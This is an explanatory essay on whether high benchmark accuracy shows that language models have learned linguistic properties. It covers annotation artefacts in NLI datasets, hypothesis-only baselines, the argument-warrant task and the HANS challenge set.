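# Does high task accuracy show that a language model has learned the linguistic property the task seems to need?

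## What is being inferred when a model scores well on a language task?

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text, in most cases by predicting the next word. At first its predictions are no better than chance. After each prediction, the training procedure compares it with the word that actually followed and adjusts the network's internal parameters to reduce the error, as Millière explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). No one tells the network about linguistic properties, which are facts about a sentence's form or meaning, such as its subject, its tense or the effect of the word "not". To find out whether a model has learned these properties anyway, researchers usually give it a task and count the right answers.

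### Tasks, training and representations

Researchers call a practical task of this kind a downstream task. Examples include deciding whether a film review is favourable and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A dataset for such a task is a collection of items with the right answers attached. Its makers split it into a training set, from which a model may learn, and a test set, which they hold back for scoring. The split stops a model from scoring well by memorising the training items. However, a model can still score well by learning a rule that happens to hold throughout the dataset but fails outside it, because the makers normally produce the test items in the same way as the training items.

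Researchers commonly get a language model to do a task by fine-tuning or prompting it. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, illustrates fine-tuning with BERT, a model from 2018. Researchers attach a small classifier to BERT's last layer and train the two together on labelled examples, here sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Larger models can do the task without this training by following a written instruction, the prompt. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, prompted current models to give a one-word answer from a short list. For the models with downloadable weights, they took the listed word with the highest probability as the answer.

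A language model encodes its input sentence as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, before it produces an answer. Harding describes this as two systems in a row. The upstream system turns the sentence into a vector, and the downstream system turns that vector into an answer. Machine-learning researchers call any such intermediate vector a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science set further conditions for using the word, for instance that the system uses the information in the vector.

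### Natural language inference

Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from a single task, natural language inference (NLI). The model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to say how they are related. The answer is "entailment" if the hypothesis cannot be false when the premise is true, "contradiction" if the hypothesis is false whenever the premise is true, and "neutral" if the premise does not settle the matter. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, illustrated the labels with a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field", and three hypotheses:

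- "There are animals outdoors." (entailment)
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." (neutral)
- "The pets are sitting on a couch." (contradiction)

The last label depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene, which is why Bowman and colleagues asked for alternative captions to one photo. Without that convention, the pair is not a contradiction, because two dogs can run while other pets sit on a couch. Similarly, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" could be a contradiction or neutral, depending on whether the reader imagines one boat or two.

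Three English datasets recur in this literature.

- SICK dates from 2014. Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, took descriptions of images and videos, rewrote them by fixed kinds of transformation (a paraphrase, a contradictory version, a version with most of the same words and a different meaning), and paired the results into about 10,000 items, which crowdworkers labelled.
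- SNLI followed in 2015, with 570,152 pairs. Bowman and colleagues showed about 2,500 crowdworkers photo captions without the photos and had them write one hypothesis for each label.
- MNLI applied nearly the same recipe to ten genres of written and spoken American English, from telephone calls to travel guides, and came to 433,000 pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, introduced it because image captions rarely involve things like belief, modality or the order of events.

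Accuracy, the share of test items a system gets right, is hard to interpret without knowing what a system could score without reading the items. With three labels, random guessing scores 33.3%. But more than half of the pairs in SICK are neutral, so a program that always answers "neutral" scores 56.7%. The median system in the 2014 competition scored 77.06%, which is 44 points above guessing but only 20 above that program. SNLI and MNLI are close to balanced because each worker had to write one hypothesis per label, so always giving the most common answer scores about 35%.

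Human agreement also sets a soft ceiling on accuracy. On MNLI, an individual annotator's label matches the majority label 88.7% of the time. The best system that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI alone reached about 72%. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis prompted two models with downloadable weights, without fine-tuning them, and measured 88.9% for Qwen3.8-27B and 89.3% for OLMo 3 32B. By this measure, such models label sentence pairs about as well as a person does.

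### From the score to the property

It is tempting to go further and credit the model with whatever a person would need in order to do the task. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. Doing the task requires a grasp of property P.
2. The model does the task well.
3. So the model has learned P.

People who build datasets have described them in ways that invite the inference from high accuracy to linguistic knowledge. Williams and colleagues say that a model must handle phenomena such as quantification, coreference, tense, belief and modality to succeed at NLI. Marelli and colleagues designed SICK so that methods working word by word would struggle and systems would have to compose the meaning of whole sentences. Harding notes that it is natural to think that, because the task is linguistic, the model presumably does it by representing linguistic properties.

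The problem is in step 1. NLI over all possible sentence pairs may well require a grasp of negation, but the model was tested on only a few thousand pairs. Whether those pairs require it is an empirical question about the dataset.

For SICK, Marelli and colleagues paired the premise "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" with the hypothesis "A sea turtle is not hunting for fish". A system can label this pair by working out what each sentence claims, seeing that "not" reverses the claim, and concluding that both cannot be true of the same turtle. It can also follow the rule "if the hypothesis contains *not*, answer contradiction", which doesn't use the premise but gets the same mark. Telling the two methods apart requires a different premise, such as "The sea turtle is asleep on the beach". The hypothesis then follows from the premise, but the rule still gives "contradiction". If the test set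 has few items like this, a system that understands negation and a system that only detects the word "not" can get nearly the same score.

The word "not" is a cue here, meaning a surface feature that correlates with the right answer in the dataset. The rule is a heuristic, or shortcut. Human writers produce such items too. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) includes an SNLI pair in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and the contradiction describes her as "not taking money" for them.

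High accuracy can still be evidence that a model has learned a linguistic property. For this inference, *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), a paper on how models handle singular and plural, requires a task that can be solved *only* with information about the property. Good performance on such a task shows that the model uses the property. More loosely, a high score supports the conclusion to the extent that a model without the property would have scored lower. For most datasets, nobody had measured that difference when the scores were first published.

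### The problem as stated in 2018

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) gave an influential statement of the difficulty in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*. They studied sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that stand for whole sentences. Researchers at the time ranked these embeddings mainly by their performance on downstream tasks, and Conneau and colleagues had two distinct complaints about this practice.

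The first is complexity. A system may correctly classify "A movie that doesn't aim too high, but it doesn't need to" as expressing an opinion, but it could have relied on any mixture of the negation, the contrast, the evaluative idiom and the word "movie". Conneau and colleagues add that it would also be hard to say how a human reaches that answer. Even if the dataset were flawless, success on a task that draws on many abilities would be poor evidence for any particular one.

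Their other complaint is that complex tasks can carry hidden biases for a model to exploit. Their example is SICK, where checking for negation words alone gives good accuracy. This problem is more serious, since the score might not depend at all on the ability in question. Their remedy was probing, which means testing the vectors directly with simpler questions.

The models of 2018 are obsolete, but benchmark performance is still the primary evidence for claims about language understanding, according to Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026). The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. The term "construct validity" comes from psychological testing. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) explains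 that the task there is to connect something unobservable, such as reasoning ability, with a concrete measurement, such as a reasoning test.

Strong models can also score well on a task without having learned the linguistic property it seems to need. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong results on established tests had difficulty with tasks in invented languages. One of these models had scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The paper's explanation is that some of the established tests probably do not require the abilities they are named for.

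### Three meanings of "has learned the property"

Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "learned". An example of a linguistic property is the number of a sentence's subject, singular or plural. In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", the verb has to be "are" because the subject is "keys", although the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet". Someone who claims that a model has learned subject number may mean any of the following.

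- **Behaviour.** The model behaves correctly wherever the property matters: it prefers "are" here, and the right verb form in other sentences too, including those with a misleading noun in between.
- **Decodability.** The number of the subject is recoverable from the model's representations.
- **Use.** The model relies on that information to reach its answer.

Test scores are evidence for the claim about behaviour, but an ordinary test set doesn't cover everything that "wherever" includes. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, similarly requires robustness, meaning that the behaviour should survive small changes in the circumstances, including changes the system never happens to meet. The choice of test items therefore matters a great deal. Millière recounts a 2016 experiment in which an early neural language model chose the wrong verb form only 6.78% of the time in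 simple sentences. With four misleading nouns between subject and verb, it did much worse than chance. The simple sentences alone would have suggested that it had learned subject-verb agreement. By 2019 BERT was handling the hard sentences almost perfectly, so the earlier model's failure did not reflect a limit of neural networks in general.

Bad scores can also mislead. In 2023 a research team asked versions of GPT-3 directly whether sentences were grammatical and got poor, unstable answers with a bias towards "yes". Another team later paired each of the same sentences with a minimally different one and compared the probabilities that language models gave to the two versions. With this method, the models scored at or near ceiling on most of the constructions. Millière points out that answering a question about grammaticality takes more than grammar, since the model must also have learned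 what the word "grammatical" means and be able to put its own sensitivity to grammar into words.

Researchers test decodability with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the property off the model's frozen representations. A successful probe detects information in a technical sense that Yetman explains. The mutual information between a representation R and a property z is I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z), where H(R) measures how unpredictable R is and H(R|z) how unpredictable it remains once z is known. Any value above zero counts as carrying information, which is a low bar. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but a traveller uses only the information about the streets. Similarly, Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe can show that a representation correlates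 with a property without showing that the model uses the property in its predictions. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats the warning for current work.

To support the claim that a model uses the subject's number to choose a verb, researchers have to intervene. They alter or remove the part of the representation that carries the number and see whether the model's choice of verb changes. If the model was relying on that information, it should choose the correct verb less often.

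A model can also use a property and still get the answer wrong. Yetman imagines a traveller who holds the map with its compass rose reversed, and whose wrong turns all depend on the map. Harding gives a linguistic example, a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has classified "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the right explanation, the model uses parts of speech but has misclassified one, and a test score would record only the error.

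The strongest cases that a model has learned a linguistic property combine several kinds of evidence. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a commentary on whether language models have learned language, argues that today's models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences and do not rely purely on shallow heuristics. It cites careful behavioural tests but gives more weight to probing and causal interventions, because these begin to explain why a model produces its output.

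## How far can a negation word get a system on an entailment test?

On SICK, a check for negation words finds most of the contradictions and none of the entailments. Lai and Hockenmaier (2014) measured this in *Illinois-LH* while analysing their entry in that year's competition. Their system combined ten kinds of feature, such as the share of words the two sentences have in common and the number of antonym pairs. One of the ten recorded whether either sentence contained "not", "no" or "nobody". Lai and Hockenmaier included it because contradictions in SICK often contain an explicit negation, as in the pair about the sea turtle.

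They then trained a classifier on this feature alone and compared it with the full system on held-out pairs. The figures are percentages of correct labels.

| | All pairs | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation feature alone | 61.0 | 85.4 | 0.0 | 86.4 |
| Full system | 84.2 | 86.5 | 83.3 | 77.0 |

A classifier with one yes/no feature can give only two answers. This one answered "contradiction" when it found a negation word and "neutral" when it didn't, so it got every entailment example wrong. Overall, it scored only about four points higher than it would have by always answering "neutral".

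The two rows together imply that about 15 of every 100 pairs were contradictions and about 57 were neutral. The rule correctly labelled about 13 of the 15 contradictions, but it also labelled about 8 of the 57 neutral pairs "contradiction" because they contain a negation word too. Its "contradiction" labels were therefore right at most about six times in ten.

Conneau and colleagues' remark that checking for negation words gives good accuracy on SICK is therefore true only of contradictions. The full system labelled fewer contradictions correctly than the word check did, presumably because it weighed the negation word against other features that pointed to a different label. So a score of 77% or even 86% on SICK's contradictions is no evidence that a system works out what a negation applies to.

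### Answering without the premise

Lai and Hockenmaier could test for negation because they already suspected it was a cue, but a hypothesis-only baseline can detect cues without researchers suspecting a particular one. Researchers delete the premises from an ordinary NLI dataset and train a classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Because the label describes a relation between two sentences, one sentence should not be enough to predict it. If the classifier is much more accurate than always guessing the most common label, the hypotheses must contain cues.

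Two teams published this test in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% on the test set with the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on the test set with other genres, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network that reads the words in order and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI.

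Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a classifier can identify the label for some items and guesses at random on the rest. A score of 67% then means it can identify the label for about half of SNLI, and a score of 53.9% means it can do so for about three tenths of MNLI, which are still large shares for a task that should be impossible.

A better classifier also finds more cues. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, repeated the hypothesis-only test with RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, and reached 71.6% on SNLI and about 60% on MNLI. A hypothesis-only score is therefore a lower bound on how well the labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone.

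### Which words go with which label

To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training set:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were independent. PMI is zero for a word that is equally common under all labels and positive for a word that is more common under the given label than overall.

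*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) reports word counts from 133,629 SNLI training pairs. "Nobody" appears in 592 hypotheses, and 93% of these, about 551, are contradictions. Contradictions make up a third of the data, so "Nobody" is 0.93 / 0.333 = 2.79 times as common among them as chance would predict (a natural logarithm of 1.03).

A word that occurs a handful of times can get the same raw PMI as one that occurs thousands of times. Gururangan and colleagues corrected for this by adding 100 to the count of every word under every label. For "Nobody", 551 out of 592 becomes 651 out of 892, and the PMI drops to 0.78. Here is the same calculation for two more words.

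| Word | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI | PMI after adding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody" | 592 | 93% | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| "No" (capitalised) | 134 | 93% | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| "sleeping" | 1,747 | 84% | 0.92 | 0.83 |

With the correction, "sleeping" comes out as the strongest of the three cues, although it isn't a negation word.

Gururangan and colleagues found characteristic words for all three labels, and most of them suggest a way of writing hypotheses quickly.

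- **Entailment** goes with general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which probably replaced a dog, a guitar or a beach in the caption. Vague quantities such as "some" and "at least" replaced exact numbers.
- **Neutral** goes with added detail that the caption neither supports nor rules out: "tall", "sad", "favorite", or a reason that begins with "because".
- **Contradiction** goes with "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", but also with "sleeping", which is incompatible with nearly any activity in a photo. "Cat" is on the list as well, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

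Hypothesis length is also a cue. Adding detail makes a sentence longer, and the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written some of the entailed ones by deleting parts of the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word comes from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Length is a weaker cue in MNLI, possibly because its genres are more varied.

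### Each cue is rare

Negation explains very little of the 67%. Among the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI, the most frequent appears in only 3.2% of the contradictions. In MNLI the corresponding figure is 7.6%.

The word "Nobody" alone adds little to a system's overall score. A program that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "Nobody" and guesses otherwise gets about 551 of the 592 items containing the word right, compared with about 197 by guessing. That is a gain of 354 items out of 133,629, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point. Proebsting and Poliak gave a simple classifier only the ten most informative words in SNLI, and it barely beat always choosing the most common label. With the whole vocabulary, the same kind of classifier reached 64%.

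One rule covers most of the contradictions in SICK, while the hypothesis-only score on SNLI comes from many small regularities. Removing negation words from SNLI would leave nearly all of these regularities in place, so testing negation alone can't settle whether a model exploits cues in the dataset.

### How the writers left these cues

Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts and trace them to workers saving time by following a fixed routine for each of the three labels. Poliak and colleagues add that the instructions neither guided the workers towards less obvious contradictions nor gave them a reason to look for any. If the caption describes people doing something, a worker can write "they are asleep" without any thought, and it is a correct contradiction.

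Workers may also have picked up some of the routines from the instructions, which included the example of the two dogs running through a field. Its entailed hypothesis replaces the dogs with "animals" and the field with "outdoors", and drops the number. Its neutral hypothesis adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues found all of these changes in the data and think that the example primed the workers. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group that saw a different example.

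*The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) gives better evidence that the wording of an assignment changes how people write. It examined the story cloze task, a test of common sense in which a system reads four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. The test's creators had the same person write the right and wrong endings for each story, so that differences between authors could not reveal the answer, and they required both endings to be sensible when read on their own. They also tried nine simple methods, all of which scored near chance.

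Schwartz and colleagues trained a classifier that never received the story. Its features were the length of the ending, short runs of characters, and short runs of words with each noun, verb, adjective or adverb replaced by its part-of-speech tag. These features carried information about style but little about content. The classifier chose the right ending 72.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing and 2.3 points below the best published system. Wrong endings were slightly shorter, used fewer pronouns and contained more negative words such as "hates".

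Another comparison used only coherent endings. Some were by people who had written the whole story themselves, and the rest were by people who had continued someone else's four sentences. The classifier still identified the group correctly 68.5% of the time, which differences in coherence can't explain. Giving the two groups different assignments was enough to make their sentences detectably different.

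Artefacts can also arise without human haste. Proebsting and Poliak had three language models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) write hypotheses from SNLI's instructions. BERT, trained on these hypotheses without the premises, predicted the label with 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. The models repeated themselves more than people do. The phrase "swimming in a pool", for example, appears over 10,000 times in the training set GPT-4 generated. The simple classifier scored above 60% on each of the three datasets using only ten words.

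Some cues came from the examples in the prompt. "Someone" and "catch", which appear in an example of a neutral hypothesis, became cues for the neutral label in Llama's dataset. The BERT classifier trained on human hypotheses was more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on new human ones, so GPT-4 seems to have repeated many of the crowdworkers' patterns more regularly than they did. It could do this with little use of negation. None of its ten most frequent cues for contradiction is "not", "no" or "nobody", whereas "not" appears 8,068 times in Mistral's dataset, 94% of them in contradictions.

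### Easy and hard items

The hypothesis-only classifier shows that a system can score well on SNLI without the premise. To investigate whether systems that get both sentences benefit from the same cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. They called an item easy if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard otherwise. They then trained three of the best NLI systems of the time on the ordinary training data and scored them on each part.

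DIIN, the strongest of the three, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, with 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The other two systems had gaps of 21 and 23 points between easy and hard items. On the MNLI test set with genres it had trained on, DIIN scored 87.6% on easy items and 64.1% on hard ones.

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the systems relied heavily on artefacts and that the field had overestimated its progress. The split supports the second claim better than the first. A system that followed exactly the same cues as fastText would get every hard item wrong, and one that guessed would get a third of them right. DIIN got nearly three quarters right, so it must have made real use of the premise. But 86.5% clearly overestimates how well DIIN would do on pairs without these cues.

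It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from cues, because the hard items may be harder for other reasons. For instance, a mislabelled item is more likely to end up in the hard set, and a system that understands both sentences will get it wrong. Human scores on the two sets would have helped to separate these explanations, but Gururangan and colleagues did not collect any. The three systems date from 2016 to 2018, but in November 2026 Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a different method and found that cues in the hypothesis still matter for large language models.

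### Why deleting the easy items does not help

An obvious remedy is to delete the easy items and keep the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues considered this and saw two problems.

First, deleting easy examples creates new cues. Of the 592 hypotheses with "Nobody", about 551 are contradictions. A classifier that has learned this association gets those 551 right, so they count as easy and are deleted. The remaining 41 or so are all neutral or entailed, so a model trained on the cleaned dataset can learn that "Nobody" always rules out contradiction. The new rule is in a way worse than the old one, since it goes against what the word normally does to a sentence.

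The other problem with removing easy items is that they contain things a model ought to learn. "Animal" is a cue for entailment because workers used it to replace "dog", and a dog is an animal. Removing all such items gives a model fewer chances to learn this kind of inference.

Both problems arise because an artefact is a fault in the proportions of a dataset, not in any single item. "Nobody is outside" may correctly contradict its premise, but too many of the hypotheses with "Nobody" have the same label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing cues across the labels, which means adding items in which "Nobody" appears in an entailed or neutral hypothesis. Later dataset builders have tried several ways of doing this.

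### Other entailment datasets

Poliak and colleagues ran their baseline on ten NLI datasets, and on six of them it clearly did better than always guessing the most common label. They grouped the datasets by how they were made. The largest gains, 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MNLI, came where people had written hypotheses for the dataset. The gains were smaller on the five datasets whose makers had paired sentences automatically and asked people only to label them, and three of those five had no gain.

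SICK was one of those three. The baseline scored 56.87%, exactly the score from always guessing the most common label. Lai and Hockenmaier's negation feature had already beaten that strategy by about four points, but it used both sentences, while the baseline used only one. The baseline's classifier may also have been too weak, since Saxon and colleagues used RoBERTa-large to get 60.0% from SICK's hypotheses alone, four points above always guessing the most common label. A dataset that passes this check may still contain cues, either in the premise or in patterns the classifier missed.

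Bad grammar can also be a cue. Hypotheses in a dataset called FN+ came from automatically replacing a word with a supposed paraphrase. Bad replacements often gave broken sentences, such as "That is the way the system creations", which were labelled "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues inspected 50 hypotheses that their classifier had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed. They found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others, so the classifier had apparently learned to spot bad grammar.

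A high hypothesis-only score can also come from general knowledge. On the SPR dataset, the baseline scored 86.6%, six points above the best published result from systems that used both sentences. Many SPR hypotheses have the form "X was sentient", and the classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can do this without a premise. Poliak and colleagues distinguish such knowledge from accidents of the dataset, and they don't consider using it strictly wrong. It is still a reason not to credit the system with inference, because the system didn't use the premise.

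They recommended that every new NLI dataset come with a hypothesis-only score. The problem persisted after it became known. Saxon and colleagues tested ten datasets, several of them published after 2018, and found that in each one, at least one of the two sentences could help predict the label on its own. On ANLI, a 2020 dataset whose makers tried to exclude such cues, a model given only the hypotheses still scored 48.2%, compared with 33.5% for always choosing the most common label. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores between 21% and 29% for two language models, which is below chance. This is a good sign, though the check is most informative when the classifier has trained on hypotheses from the same dataset, because otherwise it can't learn cues peculiar to that dataset.

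### Questions about pictures

The same test works for any task whose input has several parts. In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016) applied it to Visual7W, a dataset of photos with a question and four possible answers. The three wrong answers were written by people. The researchers trained a small network to judge whether an answer was correct and varied which parts of the input it received.

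| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 52.9% |
| Answers and question | 58.5% |
| Answers and image | 63.8% |
| Answers, question and image | 67.1% |

Guessing gives 25%, and people score 96.0%. The network picked the right answer more than half the time when it was given neither the photo nor the question. An earlier system that used both had scored 52.1%. On questions about colours and shapes, the full network scored about 57%, and the version without the photo scored 52%. So the photo added only about five points on questions that nobody can properly answer without it.

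Jabri and colleagues also tested whether the network's learning transferred between datasets. When they trained it on another visual dataset and tested it on Visual7W, the accuracy of the version given answers and images fell from 63.8% to 29.4%, close to guessing. A test set drawn from the training dataset could not have revealed this drop. They infer that the two datasets distribute their answers very differently, although the photos in both come from the same collection.

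### "Not" in arguments

The most drastic case also involves the word "not". Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task that gives a system a claim, a reason for it, and two possible background assumptions, called warrants. The system must choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In their example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The right warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

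BERT got 77% right in its best run. Guessing gives 50%, and untrained people score about 80%. Niven and Kao found this suspicious, because the task seems to require knowledge about search engines and monopolies that nobody had given BERT.

Niven and Kao measured the strength of a cue by its coverage and productivity. *Coverage* is the share of items in which the cue appears in only one of the two warrants, so that a system could use it to choose. *Productivity* is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is the right one. For "not", coverage is 64% and productivity is 61%. A system that picks the warrant with "not" on those items and guesses on the rest would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. On the test portion alone, productivity is only 52%, and the same strategy scores between 51% and 52%. "Not" was the strongest single cue they found, but it can't by itself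 account for an accuracy of 77%.

Niven and Kao tested all the cues in the warrants together by training BERT on the warrants without the claim or the reason. Nobody can tell which of two warrants supports an argument without knowing the argument, yet BERT's best run reached 71%. Adding the reason raised this by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these up and conclude that cues account for the whole 77%. The figures add up, but they are not very strong evidence, because they come from the best of 20 runs in each condition and the runs varied a good deal.

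In their other, more convincing experiment, they made a second version of each item by negating the claim and keeping the reason and both warrants. If the claim is now "Google is a harmful monopoly", the warrant that was wrong becomes right. Every warrant in the combined dataset is right once and wrong once, so no word in a warrant can predict the answer. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the combined dataset and scored 53% in its best run.

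Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* compares the case with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to solve simple intellectual problems but was responding to involuntary signals from its handler. The article also points out that Niven and Kao call their partial-input tests "probing experiments", although they did not train a probe.

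Niven and Kao looked at the items that were easy for each model and found that BERT's contained "not" less often than those of two simpler models. BERT had learned when to disregard the word and use other, subtler combinations of cues. A test that checked only for reliance on "not" would therefore have understated how much BERT depended on cues.

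## Do trained models really rely on heuristics, and can equal scores hide different models?

A cue in a dataset shows only that a model could use it. Researchers can check whether a trained model does by testing it on items where the suspected heuristic gives the wrong answer. Niven and Kao made such items by negating the claims of existing arguments. Another method is to delete words that a reader would need and see whether accuracy falls, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did with whole word classes.

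A challenge set tests whether a model relies on a heuristic that researchers suspect it uses. They work out which items the heuristic gets wrong and test the model on those. A model that follows the heuristic will fail nearly all of them, however well it does on an ordinary test set. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), the best-known challenge set for NLI.

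### Three rules about shared words

HANS targets three heuristics. Each gives the answer "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats material from the premise.

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The rule wrongly infers "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced", but the doctor did the dancing.
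- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the clause "the artist slept" but leaves open whether the artist slept.

Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap. All three rules work well on MNLI, as these counts from its training set show.

| Heuristic | Items it gets right | Items it gets wrong |
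|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap (all cases) | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

The lexical overlap rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. Of the 261 counterexamples, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, like "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn to answer "contradiction" for such pairs and keep the overlap rule for everything else, which leaves only 128 counterexamples among 392,702 training items. One is the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

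The strict overlap rule applies to about 2,400 MNLI training items (0.6%), so it can't explain a model's 84% score on MNLI. A looser version, in which entailment is more likely the more words the sentences share, would cover many more items. HANS tests one kind of sentence pair, and a model that fails on it may still use better methods to label most of MNLI.

### How the items are made

McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from templates. For each of three heuristics, they wrote five templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They produced 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. One subsequence template pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

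The templates rule out some other explanations for a model's answers. They use nouns that can plausibly be either the subject or the object of the verb. Otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" because books don't read, without comparing it with the premise. They also use only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each construction the templates need. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model trained only on examples where the object of "believed" is a noun, not a clause, could hardly be expected to know this.

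HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", and a model's answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" because the line between them was often unclear. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge.

The half of HANS where the heuristics are right is as important as the other half, because without it a model that always answered "non-entailment" would get a perfect score.

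### What the first four models did

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and BERT was pretrained on a large body of text. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives 50% on HANS.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, heuristic right | Lexical overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
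|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The models answered "entailment" to nearly everything. DA has no access to word order, so it could not have done otherwise on the lexical overlap items. ESIM does have word order information but apparently didn't use it.

BERT's 16% on lexical overlap is an average over very different results. BERT rejected 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none in which the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

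People do not make the same errors. Three linguists who were unfamiliar with HANS got 97% right. Ninety-five crowdworkers got only 76%, but they did about equally well on "entailment" pairs (75%) and "non-entailment" pairs (77%). If they had been following the overlap rule, they would have done much better on the entailment pairs.

BERT's score of zero on swapped sentences is surprising because other researchers had found the same version of BERT good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling the subject from the object. McCoy and colleagues doubt that training on MNLI removed this ability. They suggest that BERT still had information about subjects and objects, but that training on MNLI did too little to teach it to use that information for entailment.

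### Adding counterexamples to the training data

If MNLI contains too few counterexamples, adding some should help. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new items built from the HANS templates, equal to about 8% of MNLI's training set, and retrained the models. BERT and ESIM then scored 100% on almost every part of HANS, and SPINN scored at least 90%. DA still failed on most of the lexical overlap items that depend on word order.

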